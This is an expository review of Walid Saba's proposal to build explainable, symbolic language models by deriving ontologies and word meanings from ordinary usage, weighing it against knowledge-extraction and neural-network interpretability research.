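# Walid Saba's proposal for symbolic reverse engineering of language at scale

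## Saba's argument and the ideas behind it

Symbolic reverse engineering of language at scale is a proposal for building language models out of explicit, readable symbols. A program would work through a very large body of ordinary language and record what people can sensibly say of each kind of thing. It would then use those records to derive the meanings of words and an ontology, a structured account of what types of things exist and how they relate. The computer scientist Walid Saba proposed this in 2023 as an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

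Saba was then a researcher at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. He had joined it that year from industry, according to *Keynotes* (2023), the speakers' page of the ER 2023 conference on conceptual modeling. He had previously worked at two Silicon Valley start-ups, AT&T Bell Labs and IBM, and taught at universities for seven years.

Saba set out the proposal in three papers in 2023. *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, from May, gives the fullest account of the method, with the argument, the procedure and a formula for how similar two concepts are. *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models*, a short draft from August, condenses the same material and omits the formula. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, from September, adds a long list of sentences that an LLM misinterpreted. Springer published the September paper in the ER 2023 proceedings,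 and Saba gave a keynote on the proposal at the conference that November.

### Symbols, weights and the company a word keeps

A symbolic system stores knowledge as discrete items that a person can read, such as "a car is a vehicle", and combines them by explicit rules. A neural network stores knowledge subsymbolically, spread over billions of numerical weights that need not mean anything individually. In a 2023 interview with Tyler Wells Lynch in *EAI Researcher*, Saba gave the example of a person's age. A database has a column for it, but nobody can point to where a neural network stores it. Saba concludes that such networks will never be explainable.

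Despite that difference, LLMs and Saba's proposal start from the same idea about meaning. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, a claim now known as the distributional hypothesis. The saying "you shall know a word by the company it keeps," attributed to the British linguist J. R. Firth, expresses the same idea.

A program can count which words occur near "tea" and "coffee" and turn the counts into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, without being given a definition of either word. Both words occur near "cup", "drink" and "hot", so their embeddings are close together, while the embedding for "Thursday" is far from both. Saba observes that the distributional hypothesis doesn't require a word's contexts to be represented as numbers. A program could just as well record, in words, that people pour tea, brew it and call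 it strong, and then compare that record with the one for coffee.

The hypothesis has a known weakness, which Saba himself had pointed out. In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (2021), an essay for The Gradient, he noted that opposites such as "big" and "small" occur in the same contexts. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. He argued that statistics of use cannot capture this difference. The symbolic version seems to inherit the problem, since almost anything that can sensibly be called big can also sensibly be called small. A record of sensible uses is good at showing what type of thing a word applies to, but much worse at distinguishing two words that apply to the same things.

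### The argument from strategy

The case for symbols rests on an account of why LLMs succeeded. It appears in nearly the same form in all three papers, and Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, repeated it a year later almost unchanged. Laid out as steps, it runs:

1. Decades of top-down work on language began from a theory and failed, because nobody had agreed principles to begin from.
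2. LLMs began from how people use language, and they succeeded.
3. So the bottom-up strategy explains the success, and the neural form in which LLMs store what they learn does not.
4. So the same strategy is worth trying with symbols, which would also escape the defects of neural networks.

Saba uses "top-down" broadly. Noam Chomsky postulated an innate universal grammar. Richard Montague held that the tools of mathematical logic could specify English as precisely as a formal language. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out to write down common sense as a vast collection of facts and rules. Saba faults all three, along with George Lakoff's cognitive linguistics, for postulating how language or the mind is organized with very little established knowledge to build on. He was blunter in the interview with Lynch, saying that "anybody doing top-down is playing God."

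The complaint about foundations is fair, but it is less certain that weak foundations caused the failures. Chomsky was trying to explain how people acquire language, so the poor performance of software built on his ideas is only indirect evidence against them. Cyc's difficulties might have come as much from the labor of entering common sense by hand as from any lack of first principles.

Step 3 is harder to accept. The older systems were top-down and mostly symbolic, while LLMs are bottom-up and neural. The papers include no comparison that would separate the effects of these two changes. The obvious comparison would be between a symbolic model and a neural model that both learn bottom-up from the same large body of text.

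If the old symbolic systems were also top-down, their failure does not show that symbols were at fault, so Saba's proposal to try symbols bottom-up is a reasonable experiment. But expecting it to succeed requires assuming that the bottom-up strategy would have worked about as well with any representation, and the papers give no evidence for that.

Saba's own account of the history is evidence against this. The distributional hypothesis dates from 1954, and the essay in The Gradient places the turn to data-driven methods in the early 1990s. Yet according to the May paper, embeddings captured only the meanings of words until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design on which today's LLMs are built. Saba says that embeddings began to encode syntax only then, and attributes the leap in ability to transformers "along with massive scale". The bottom-up strategy had been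 in use for a quarter of a century by then, so the changes were in the network and how large people could make it.

The weights plausibly matter too, because of how networks learn. When a network predicts the wrong word, the training procedure shifts its weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Weights can take any value, so a slightly better setting is nearly always close by, and billions of small corrections add up. Related words also share weights, so what the network learns from sentences about oranges carries over to mandarins.

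A store of discrete facts has no obvious counterpart to this gradual adjustment. Each fact is either included or left out, so a program for improving the store has to search among combinations of facts or settle each one separately. Saba's records give each item a number for how typical it is, but the papers describe no procedure for using mistakes to correct those numbers. Gradual adjustment may be what lets a bottom-up strategy work at scale.

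The closest work to the missing comparison is *Infini-gram* (2024), which revives the n-gram model, an old kind of language model with no neural weights. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows a given string of words and predicts the next word from those counts. *Infini-gram* extends the method to strings of any length and to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The result is bottom-up, enormous and open to inspection, and the researchers report that it can improve existing neural models, which is a more modest role than replacing them. Still, this is weak evidence against Saba, because strings of words are not the symbols he has in mind, and a table of counts contains no statement that an apple is a food.

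Saba's own demonstrations don't settle the matter either. He asked GPT-4 for sample lists of what one can sensibly say of a book, a step he introduced with the word "ironically". The symbols in those lists therefore come from a neural network that had already done the learning.

### A critic who was impressed

Many critics of LLMs would not make the concession in step 2, and Saba himself had not always made it. In his 2021 essay, he called the building of ever larger language models a "futile attempt" to memorize language and held that statistics could not even approximate meaning. The notes to a later episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk list a "change of heart" about LLMs and about sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In that episode, Saba argued that a thousand bright engineers, including Montague and the founders of AI, could not have built by hand the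 competence that LLMs had picked up from text alone.

By May 2023 Saba was calling the abilities of LLMs a theoretical milestone that linguists and philosophers had to reckon with. He thought two famous objections to machine understanding had lost their force. One was Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 argument that computers would never know what is relevant in a given situation. Saba answered that GPT-4's replies plainly are relevant. This seems right as far as it goes, since Dreyfus was predicting what computers would be able to do, and their performance can count against that prediction.

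John Searle raised a different kind of objection in 1980 with his Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside the room think he speaks the language. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their form alone is never enough to understand their meaning. Saba calls the argument "somewhat irrelevant now" because LLMs show a command of syntax and of "quite a bit of semantics too". But Searle's argument already assumes that the room's answers are flawless, so better answers from a machine do not affect it.

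Saba's real reply to Searle is in a footnote, where he holds that syntax and semantics are two sides of the same coin and that whoever masters the first has already mastered much of the second. This denies Searle's premise, and a follower of Searle would not accept it. Saba also has a stake in the outcome, because a model built from symbols and rules is, if anything, closer to the man with the rule book than an LLM is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks interpreted the same developments differently. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, he wrote that the Chinese Room had "showed up, uninvited", which suggests that he saw the thought experiment as having come true more than as having become outdated.

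The interview with Lynch groups Saba with Marcus and Chomsky as rationalists, who think the mind works with structured concepts that do not come from experience alone. Saba differs from the other two in method because he wants to find that structure in data.

The September paper is much less enthusiastic about LLMs than the one in May. It calls the excitement about them "slightly misguided", leaves out Dreyfus and Searle, and denies in its title that LLMs understand language. But it repeats that they have a handle on syntax and quite a bit of semantics. These two claims are compatible only if understanding is all or nothing, which is close to Saba's view. Saba argues that a system that turns a question into a database query has to get every part of the question right, because one mistake produces a wrong answer. By that strict standard, which people do not always meet either, a model can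 know a good deal about meaning and still not understand.

### Frege, Hobbs and Sommers

Saba presents the symbolic version of the strategy as an old idea that can now be carried out. He traces it first to the German logician Gottlob Frege, whose context principle forbids asking for the meaning of a word in isolation. Saba takes this to mean that a word gets its meaning from all the contexts in which it can appear. This reading stretches Frege's principle somewhat. In *Language, logic and ontology* (2007), Saba quoted a passage in which the philosopher Michael Dummett stresses how words combine to determine the conditions under which a sentence is true. Saba's method ignores truth and tests only whether a combination of words makes sense.

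The second source is Jerry Hobbs, a researcher at SRI International. In *Ontological Promiscuity* (1985), he observed that any account of how language relates to the world needs some theory of the world, and he described a range of choices. At one end is the correct theory, which quantum mechanics and the other sciences provide. Choosing it makes the study of meaning impossible, because that study would have to include all of science. At the other end is the assumption that the world is built just the way people talk about it, which makes the study of meaning "very nearly trivial".

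Hobbs worked near that second end. His logic admits as an entity anything a noun phrase can refer to, so in "John worships Zeus" both John and Zeus belong to the universe of discourse, though only John exists in the real world. Saba reads this as a call to reverse engineer language. Hobbs had the narrower aim of finding a simple logical notation for interpreting discourse, and he worked it out by hand on individual sentences. Saba added the idea that one might discover the world as people ordinarily talk about it by collecting what they say.

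Fred Sommers, a philosopher writing in 1963, comes closest to an actual method. Saba finds him very specific on this point, and Frege and Hobbs a little vague. Sommers began with the properties we can sensibly attribute to a thing, whether or not it has them. "Delicious apple" makes sense even if the apple is sour, but "delicious Thursday" does not. Since "delicious cake" also makes sense, apples and cakes must share some type, presumably food. Sommers thought that enough judgments of this kind would reveal a tree of types underlying the language.

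Saba had turned this into a procedure well before LLMs existed. In the 2007 paper, Saba argued that the structure of common sense must be "discovered, rather than invented", and described reverse-engineering the meanings of words from their everyday use. He proposed asking a five-year-old questions such as "does it make sense to say happy sugar?", reasoning that children who have mastered speech must already have the knowledge it requires. He built a fragment of the resulting structure by hand, checking about 1,000 adjectives and verbs against about 1,000 nouns. Checking every pair would require about a million judgments, and he planned to draw some of the answers from a large corpus.

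## How the method builds an ontology and word meanings

For the 2023 papers Saba kept the procedure of 2007 almost unchanged. In the May paper, Saba calls it naive and sets it out in four steps:

1. Take a set of concepts C, to begin with nouns, and a set of properties P, to begin with adjectives and verbs.
2. For every property p and concept c, decide whether it makes sense to say p of c. If it does, app(p, c) is true.
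3. For every property, collect the set of concepts it applies to.
4. Compare these sets. If one lies wholly inside another, the concepts in the smaller set form a subtype of those in the larger.

Suppose C contains only rumor, rock, dog and teacher. All four can be OLD, and all but the rumor can be HEAVY. Only the dog and the teacher can be HUNGRY, and only the teacher can be ARTICULATE. Each set is contained in the one before it, so the four properties give a chain of types, which Saba labels entity, physical, living and human.

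The same steps also produce branches. People assemble cars, computers and couches, so the three must share an ancestor, perhaps artifact. Cars and computers can be running or off, which makes no sense for a couch. Car and computer must therefore share a narrower type, perhaps machine, that excludes couches.

These results are more general than anything found directly in text. Saba gives app(HEAVY, physical) as a sample finding, but text contains pairs such as "heavy suitcase" and "heavy door", not "heavy physical". Getting from those pairs to Saba's rule requires two tasks that the four steps don't cover. A program would have to conclude that everything of the same kind can be heavy, including things nobody has ever described that way, and someone would then have to name the kind.

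Step 2 also needs a way to distinguish unlikely statements from nonsensical ones. The cognitive scientist Lauren Schmidt (2009), in *Meaning and compositionality as statistical induction of categories and constraints*, suggests negating the sentence. "Cows are green" is false and "cows are not green" is true, so green cows are sensible, if unlikely. "Bananas are an hour long" does not become true when negated, so it is nonsense. By this test, Saba's rule that people RIDE vehicles is too narrow, because "nobody rides mosquitoes" is true and riding a mosquito therefore makes sense. The rule seems to describe what people typically ride, though it omits horses, whereas the procedure is only supposed to determine what makes sense.

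### Primitive relations and dimensions of meaning

A true app(p, c) shows that p can apply to c, but not how the two are connected. Saba then turns the property into a noun and names the connection. "Mary is wise" becomes hasProp(Mary, wisdom), because Mary has the property of wisdom. "Carlos is ill" becomes inState(Carlos, illness), and "Sara is running" makes Sara the agentOf running. The same conversion works for whole types, so app(ARTICULATE, human) becomes hasProp(human, articulation). Each verb yields two facts. In the September paper, Saba explains that if people can manufacture tools, then a human can be the agent of manufacturing and a tool can be its object.

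Saba takes these primitive relations to be the same in every language and says that we can discover them by examining all the ways of saying "x is P". His examples, which are all in English, don't support this. "Mary is wise" and "Carlos is ill" have the same grammatical form, so whoever sorts them must already know that wisdom is a property and illness a state. His table even assigns "Sara is running" to agentOf and "Sheba is running" to participantIn. In the 2024 paper, Saba credits the primitives to the philosopher Barry Smith. This part of the ontology therefore comes from a theory, although Saba says one should not begin with a theory.

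Once the relations are in place, the method represents a word's meaning as a collection of sets. Each set, or dimension of meaning, contains everything that one relation links to the concept. For "book", the objectOf dimension includes writing and reading, the agentOf dimension includes influencing, and the hasProp dimension includes popularity. The 2024 paper uses seven such dimensions. Their members are concepts with dimensions of their own, so a reading can be boring or be something people complete. Saba points out that a program could generate text by filling slots from these sets. His example, "They completed the boring reading of the controversial book," makes sense, but it seems unlikely that anyone would say it.

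### Where the entries come from

Saba summarizes the method as starting with the analysis of a large corpus, but in his demonstrations he asked GPT-4 for 25 plausible ways to fill a gap in a sentence. For "Jon has ___ the book", the answers included "wrote", "criticized", "translated" and "bought", which he treated as things that can be done to a book. For "Das Kapital was a very ___ book", the answers included properties such as "influential" and "dense".

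The choice of sentence affects the answers. "Polemical" and "theoretical" suit *Das Kapital* much better than they suit a cookbook, and none of the 25 properties describes a book as a physical object that might be heavy or torn.

A more serious difficulty is that the lists for car, computer and couch omit verbs that make sense with those nouns. Each list contains 25 verbs. Car and computer have 12 in common, while each shares only ASSEMBLE with couch, so the grouping Saba wants is visible. But SELL, MOVE and CLEAN appear only under couch, so a program that treated missing verbs as nonsensical would wrongly reject "sell a car". RUNNING and OFF, which Saba uses to separate machines from couches, are not in the lists.

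A corpus has gaps of the same kind, because people seldom mention the obvious. Schmidt notes that hardly anyone remarks on yellow bananas or visible refrigerators. In a test on real language, she counted how often 68 nouns occurred with 45 predicates (properties, including actions) in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. Some pairs that should make sense never occurred.

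Figurative speech causes the opposite error. Taken literally, "heavy news" would put news among the physical objects. Schmidt describes the psychologist Frank Keil's test for such cases, which is to paraphrase the expression. People talk of killing an idea, but "causing an idea to cease its vital bodily functions" is absurd, so "killing" is a metaphor here. "News that weighs a lot" is absurd in the same way. The test looks sound, but somebody has to apply it to each suspicious pair.

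An obvious way to fill the gaps is to ask an LLM directly about every pair, as Saba once proposed asking a five-year-old, but the papers do not try this. The model could then accept "clean a car" even if the phrase was missing from a list of 25.

### When the sets overlap

Even perfect judgments would not guarantee a hierarchy. HEAVY applies to bricks and books, and CONTROVERSIAL applies to policies and books, but a policy can't literally be heavy and a brick can hardly be controversial. The two sets overlap at "book", but neither contains the other, so Step 4 has no place to put the word.

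Sommers's rule was that the sets for any two properties must be separate, or one must contain the other. If they overlap in any other way, the word in the overlap is ambiguous and must be split into separate senses. This works well for "bat", which names an animal and a piece of sports equipment. "Book" is harder, since one sentence can call the same book both heavy and controversial. Saba's similarity formulas refer to numbered senses such as "book 1" and "publication 3", but his papers contain no procedure for separating these senses, which has to happen before anyone compares the sets. The rule also makes the tree hard to refute, because a defender can always blame a counterexample on an ambiguous word.

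The evidence on whether people think in such trees is mixed. In 1979 Keil reported experiments in which adults and children judged which combinations were sensible. The answers of the adults and of nearly every child from kindergarten up formed a strict hierarchy, though the younger children's trees were simpler. He found the same pattern among Spanish speakers. Keil concluded that the constraint is innate. Critics such as the psychologist Susan Carey replied that there are many exceptions. Categories can also cut across each other, as when biologists group animals both by ancestry and by ecology.

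Schmidt, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Nonsense and Sensibility*, built a model that infers a tree of this kind and so addresses the problem of missing pairs. Nobody has seen a blue banana or an hour-long one, yet people know at once that only the blue one makes sense. The model reaches such judgments by assuming that data arise in three stages:

- A tree determines which pairs of object and predicate are sensible.
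- A certain share of the sensible pairs are also true.
- True pairs turn up often in the data, depending on how common each word is, and other pairs turn up rarely.

The program then works backwards from the observed counts (D) to infer which pairs are sensible (R) and which are true (T). It searches for the R and T that maximize P(D | T, R) × P(T | R) × P(R), where P(R) favors simple trees. Bananas share colors and other properties with bicycles, and bicycles can be blue, so the program places bananas with bicycles. Soccer games can last an hour but can't be blue, so under Sommers's rule, a banana that could both be blue and last an hour would violate the tree structure.

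Schmidt and colleagues tested the model on artificial data with 42 predicates and 18 objects, where they knew the right answer. They scored it with an F-measure, which is 1 when a program accepts every sensible pair and no others. When half the sensible pairs were true, the model scored 0.98 after 1,000 observations. Accepting every pair that had occurred scored 0.66.

The model did much worse when only 30% of the sensible pairs were true, scoring 0.58, and 100,000 observations raised that only to 0.61. Schmidt thinks the real share is probably below half, though she expects larger vocabularies to help. The artificial data also came from a tree. A version of the model with no tree fitted better on data that broke Sommers's rule. Saba's method could include the same comparison to check whether ordinary language has a tree.

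### Measuring similarity

Once each concept has its sets, a program can calculate how similar two concepts are. The 2023 formula takes one dimension at a time and keeps only the items the two concepts share. Each item has a weight for each concept, which measures how typical the item is of that concept, and the item's score is 1 minus the difference between the two weights. The formula averages these scores, then averages the results for all dimensions. In Saba's example, popularity has weight 0.75 for "book" and 0.72 for "publication", and controversy has 0.73 and 0.71. The scores are 0.97 and 0.98, so the similarity along the hasProp dimension is 0.975.

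The GPT-4 lists of 2023 had no weights. The 2024 paper prints lists with weights between 0 and 1, without explaining how Saba set them. These are the properties of "boy" and "lad":

| Property | boy | lad |
|---|---|---|
| handsome | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| nice | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| clever | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| pretty | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| funny | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| cute | 0.91 | – |
| naughty | 0.89 | – |
| talented | 0.77 | – |
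| adorable | – | 0.85 |
| polite | – | 0.81 |

("Clever" appears twice under "lad", and the table uses the higher weight.)

The weights of the five shared properties differ by 0.032 on average, so the 2023 formula gives a similarity of about 0.97. The 2024 paper offers other measures, including weighted Jaccard similarity. This measure takes the smaller and the larger of the two weights for each property, counting a missing property as zero, and divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. The result here is 4.16 divided by 8.55, or about 0.49.

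The 2023 formula gets 0.97 for "boy" and "lad" by ignoring half the table, although that looks like the better score for near-synonyms. The same formula could rate car and couch as identical along objectOf. They share only ASSEMBLE, but if its two weights were equal, the score would be 1, and car and computer, which share 12 verbs, could not score higher. Jaccard similarity handles this case properly, giving 0.32 for car and computer and 0.02 for car and couch even without weights.

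The Jaccard score for "boy" and "lad" is low mostly because the lists stop at eight entries. Saba's text mentions a "talented lad", yet "talented" is missing from the list for "lad". The weights are no more reliable, since every verb for "car" and "automobile" has a weight of 0.93. Saba also says that a filter removes adjectives that apply to almost anything, but "nice" is still in the lists.

A comparison with human judgments would show whether longer lists and better weights solve these problems. In the introduction to the 2024 paper, Saba promises to show that symbolic vectors outperform existing embeddings on a well-known word-similarity benchmark. He later names the WordSim353 dataset and says that experiments are under way. The paper reports no scores, so there is no evidence yet that the method measures similarity as well as the embeddings it is meant to replace.

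### What others have extracted from LLMs

Saba's demonstrations cover a handful of words. Other researchers have since extracted far larger bodies of symbolic knowledge from LLMs, most extensively in a series of knowledge bases named GPTKB. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method. A program prompts an LLM for facts about one starting subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. The program then repeats this for every new named thing that appears in the answers. The first large run, with GPT-4o-mini, produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500.

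Cost is therefore not a major obstacle, but the early versions contained many errors. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the original GPTKB paper, shows an entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham with an invented spouse. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) drew 100 million triples from GPT-4.1, and an automated check of 1,000 of them found 75.5% true and 19.5% false.

The newest version is much more accurate. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, extracted 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, mainly from GPT-5.1, for $6,992. People checked a sample of 200 triples and found that 94.5% were true and 2% false. Some of the gain may come from clearer entries, because each entity now has a short description. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share an automated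 judge rated true fell from 92.8% to 80% when the judge did not see the description.

The new version also separates senses, a step missing from Saba's procedure. Earlier versions identified things by name alone, so they mixed facts about Munich the city with facts about *Munich* the film. The eurozone has 21 members, but building by name gave it 365. Separating senses reduced the count to 30. Hu and colleagues argue that this has to happen during construction, because clustering afterwards can only merge names, not split one that covers several things. For each name extracted, an LLM is given the triple it came from and descriptions of similar existing entries, and decides whether the name refers to a new entity.

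Saba's method could borrow this technique, but the problem would be harder because the senses of "book" are closely related, while the two Munichs are plainly different things. Hu and colleagues regard ambiguity among classes, such as film or city, as rare and treat it more simply. Their classes are also less reliable than their entities, with 87% of sampled merges correct. In an ontology, a wrong merge between two types affects everything below them.

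GPTKB also differs from Saba's proposal in that it records what is true rather than what is sensible. It shows that symbolic extraction from an LLM can reach a very large scale, but it doesn't show that app(p, c) judgments would be as accurate or would form a tree. It also didn't produce a small set of relations. The new version has 207,633, including one for distance to Dresden, although nobody had told the model to use only a few.

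Research on ontology learning, in which LLMs try to reproduce parts of expert-built ontologies, bears more directly on the hierarchy. In small tests, *OntoLearner* (2026) found F scores of roughly 70–75% for identifying which types fall under which, but only 15–18% for other relations. *When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) compared 13 models on four scientific ontologies and found that other relations remained difficult at every model size. Saba's dimensions of meaning consist almost entirely of such relations, though his are fewer and more general than those in a scientific ontology.

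Automatic correction has not worked well so far either. In *OG-NSD*, Skaperdas, Cami and Bassiliades had GPT-4o-mini draft ontologies from written requirements, then fed it the errors that symbolic checkers found. The best unrepaired draft had an F score of 0.48, while the best repaired version had only 0.34. When the program aggressively tried to fix every failure, the ontology grew uncontrollably. This was a small pilot with an old model, so a current model might do better.

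The project closest in spirit to Saba's starts from a handwritten ontology. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes this ontology, which has about 9,000 concepts and took three decades to build. It includes constraints much like Saba's, for example that what people bake is a baked good. If the system reads "He baked a strudel" and doesn't know the word "strudel", it can infer that a strudel is a baked good.

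Nirenburg and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 a short text about replacing a fuse on a ship. The model added nine dictionary entries and two concepts, all of which passed automatic checks against the ontology. Passing these checks is a modest standard, and the researchers have not measured accuracy at scale. For example, the model filed "fuse" under the concept for circuit breakers, which are a different device. The error passed the checks because a circuit breaker is a physical object and can therefore be part of a panel.

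## Would a symbolic model be easier to explain?

Saba argues that only a symbolic model can be explained. In the September paper, he describes explanation as "inference in reverse", which means working back from a result to whatever produced it. He says this is possible only if the computation is invertible, so that the result determines what went in, or if the system keeps a symbolic record of its steps. He holds that neural networks meet neither condition and concludes that nobody will ever be able to explain them.

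Saba's example is one artificial neuron with two inputs. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which here leaves positive numbers unchanged. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.3 with weights of 1 and 0.9 give an output of 0.87, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.37 with both weights at 1 give the same output, as do infinitely many other combinations, so nobody can tell from 0.87 alone which combination produced it. A symbolic system doing the same arithmetic can keep a syntax tree, a branching diagram with the inputs and weights at its tips and the operations that combine them further up, so anyone can trace 0.87 back to the inputs and weights that produced it.

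### Where the argument comes from

Saba had already made this argument in a 2022 Communications of the ACM blog post, *New Research Vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn*. He was responding to Browne and Swift, who had written in 2020 that "there can be no explanation without semantics". They hoped that researchers could find meanings inside networks. Researchers might then explain that a network labeled a picture "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation (output) of only 0.32, and would have labeled it "car" at 0.87. Browne and Swift said the alternative to finding such meanings was to concede defeat.

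In the Communications of the ACM post, Saba conceded it. Infinitely many combinations could bring the hubcap neuron to 0.87, so he thought the number explained nothing. He set out the reasoning as a proof:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible composition, meaning that one can get from a whole back to its parts.
3. Composition in neural networks cannot be inverted.
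4. So nobody can explain a neural network.

Saba credits premises 2 and 3 to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who criticized neural networks as models of the mind in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". One would expect this if thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange, and they argued that networks had no such parts. Their criticism was about human thought, and Saba turned it into a claim about explaining software. Philosophers still dispute the original point. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) denies that networks are incompatible with this kind of orderly thinking, but identifies a harder version of the challenge that networks still fail.

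### What a syntax tree adds

Saba conflates three claims about networks: that nobody can recover the inputs, that there is no record of the steps, and that the steps have no meaning a person could read. He also mistakenly calls the decomposition of a network's results "undecidable". A problem is undecidable when no procedure can give the right answer in every case. Finding numbers that combine to make 0.87 is easy, and the only difficulty is that there are too many answers.

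The claim about records is the weakest. You can't tell what someone bought from a total of $87, but the receipt lists it. A syntax tree likewise records the numbers and operations that produced a result. It doesn't make arithmetic invertible, since without the tree, 12 could have come from 5 + 7 or 3 × 4 even in a symbolic system.

A program can keep the same record for a network. The tree in Saba's September paper is already a record of a neural computation, since it has the neuron's inputs and weights at its tips. Training software routinely stores such intermediate values to calculate how to adjust the weights. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that researchers can read the activation of every neuron in an LLM exactly, while a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. With a closed model such as GPT-4, only the company can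 do this, because of a commercial restriction rather than any property of neural networks.

### Recovering the input

Saba is right that a single neuron is not invertible, but a whole language model can be. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state. This state is the list of numbers that a model computes at the last token of a prompt and uses to predict the next token.

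To prove this, the researchers took any two different prompts and treated the distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. For the smooth functions that transformers use, this distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a negligible set of settings, much as a line on a sheet of paper covers none of its area. They ruled out the first case by constructing a setting for which the distance is not zero. Random starting weights fall in the negligible set with probability zero, and ordinary training does not move them into it.

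The researchers also looked for exceptions by comparing the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. They found no two alike. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the states at all its positions. Each state depends only on the current token and those before it, so SIPIT can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded state, then move on to the second. With GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average.

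*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no identical states, but the states that were hardest to tell apart moved closer together as prompts grew longer and as the researchers stored the activations less precisely.

The theorem refutes the claim that the inputs are lost, but recovering a prompt doesn't explain why the model answered as it did. The theorem also applies only to internal states. A reply isn't enough to identify the prompt, since many prompts lead to the answer "yes". Saba's definition implies that invertibility is enough for explanation, which would make LLMs explainable already. They aren't, so the definition is wrong.

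### Finding symbols inside a network

The remaining claim, that a network's steps have no readable meaning, is the one that matters. In Saba's own example, infinitely many sets of weights could produce the same similarity score of 0.975 for "book" and "publication", but the score is still easy to explain because each weight has a label such as "popularity" or "controversy".

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report the strongest evidence that labels of this kind can be found for networks too. They tested whether the internal states of networks are, in effect, symbolic structures written as numbers. In "cats chase dogs", the words are fillers, and subject, verb and object are the roles they occupy. The method, DISCOVER, assigns a list of numbers to each filler (f) and each role (r). It multiplies every number in one list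 by every number in the other, adds up the results for all the pairs, and stretches and shifts the total to fit the network:

state ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here ⊗ stands for the multiplication, and W and b for the stretching and shifting. The program learns all these values by imitating the network's states. The researchers then replace the real states with the imitations and check whether the network still behaves the same way.

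They found this structure in seven LLMs when the models processed lists and simple sentences. They then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and three ways of rewriting sentences, such as turning a statement into a question. For each task, they replaced the model's states for the input at every layer. Accuracy stayed very close to the model's own. The largest average gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

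The researchers could also edit single parts. When they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 inside the model, the answer changed from −14 to −34. In a sentence about economists stopping polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model rewrote the sentence to match. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. This is hard to reconcile with Saba's statement that the individual units are lost once a network has combined them, because nobody could replace a unit that had been lost.

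The result is limited because the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and the tasks used simple templates for which good proposals were available. DISCOVER also describes what a state contains, but not how the network builds it or turns it into an answer. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn might have seen this as some support for their view that a network could match symbolic thought only by implementing it.

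### How far interpretability has come

Finding readable structure in six tidy tasks falls far short of explaining LLM behavior in general. Keller and Eisenmann review the successes, including a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin, when naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. But they conclude that current methods explain only a narrow subset of abilities, prompts or neurons. In one project, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, which closely matched the behavior of more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that most methods for tracing a computation explain a single token, while much of the behavior people care about spans many.

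Even a successful explanation may depend on who produced it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly perform a task, in GPT-2 small. The task was to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 produced a circuit. He then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two analysts choosing different settings would have filed different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones.

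Some of this disagreement was only about circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. The study covers one task and one old, small model, so it doesn't show how well the methods work on current LLMs.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a related problem in three small but newer models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one, here Simba. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups of these neurons, with none in common, were each enough to cause the change. Naming either group as *the* reason for the original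 answer would be misleading.

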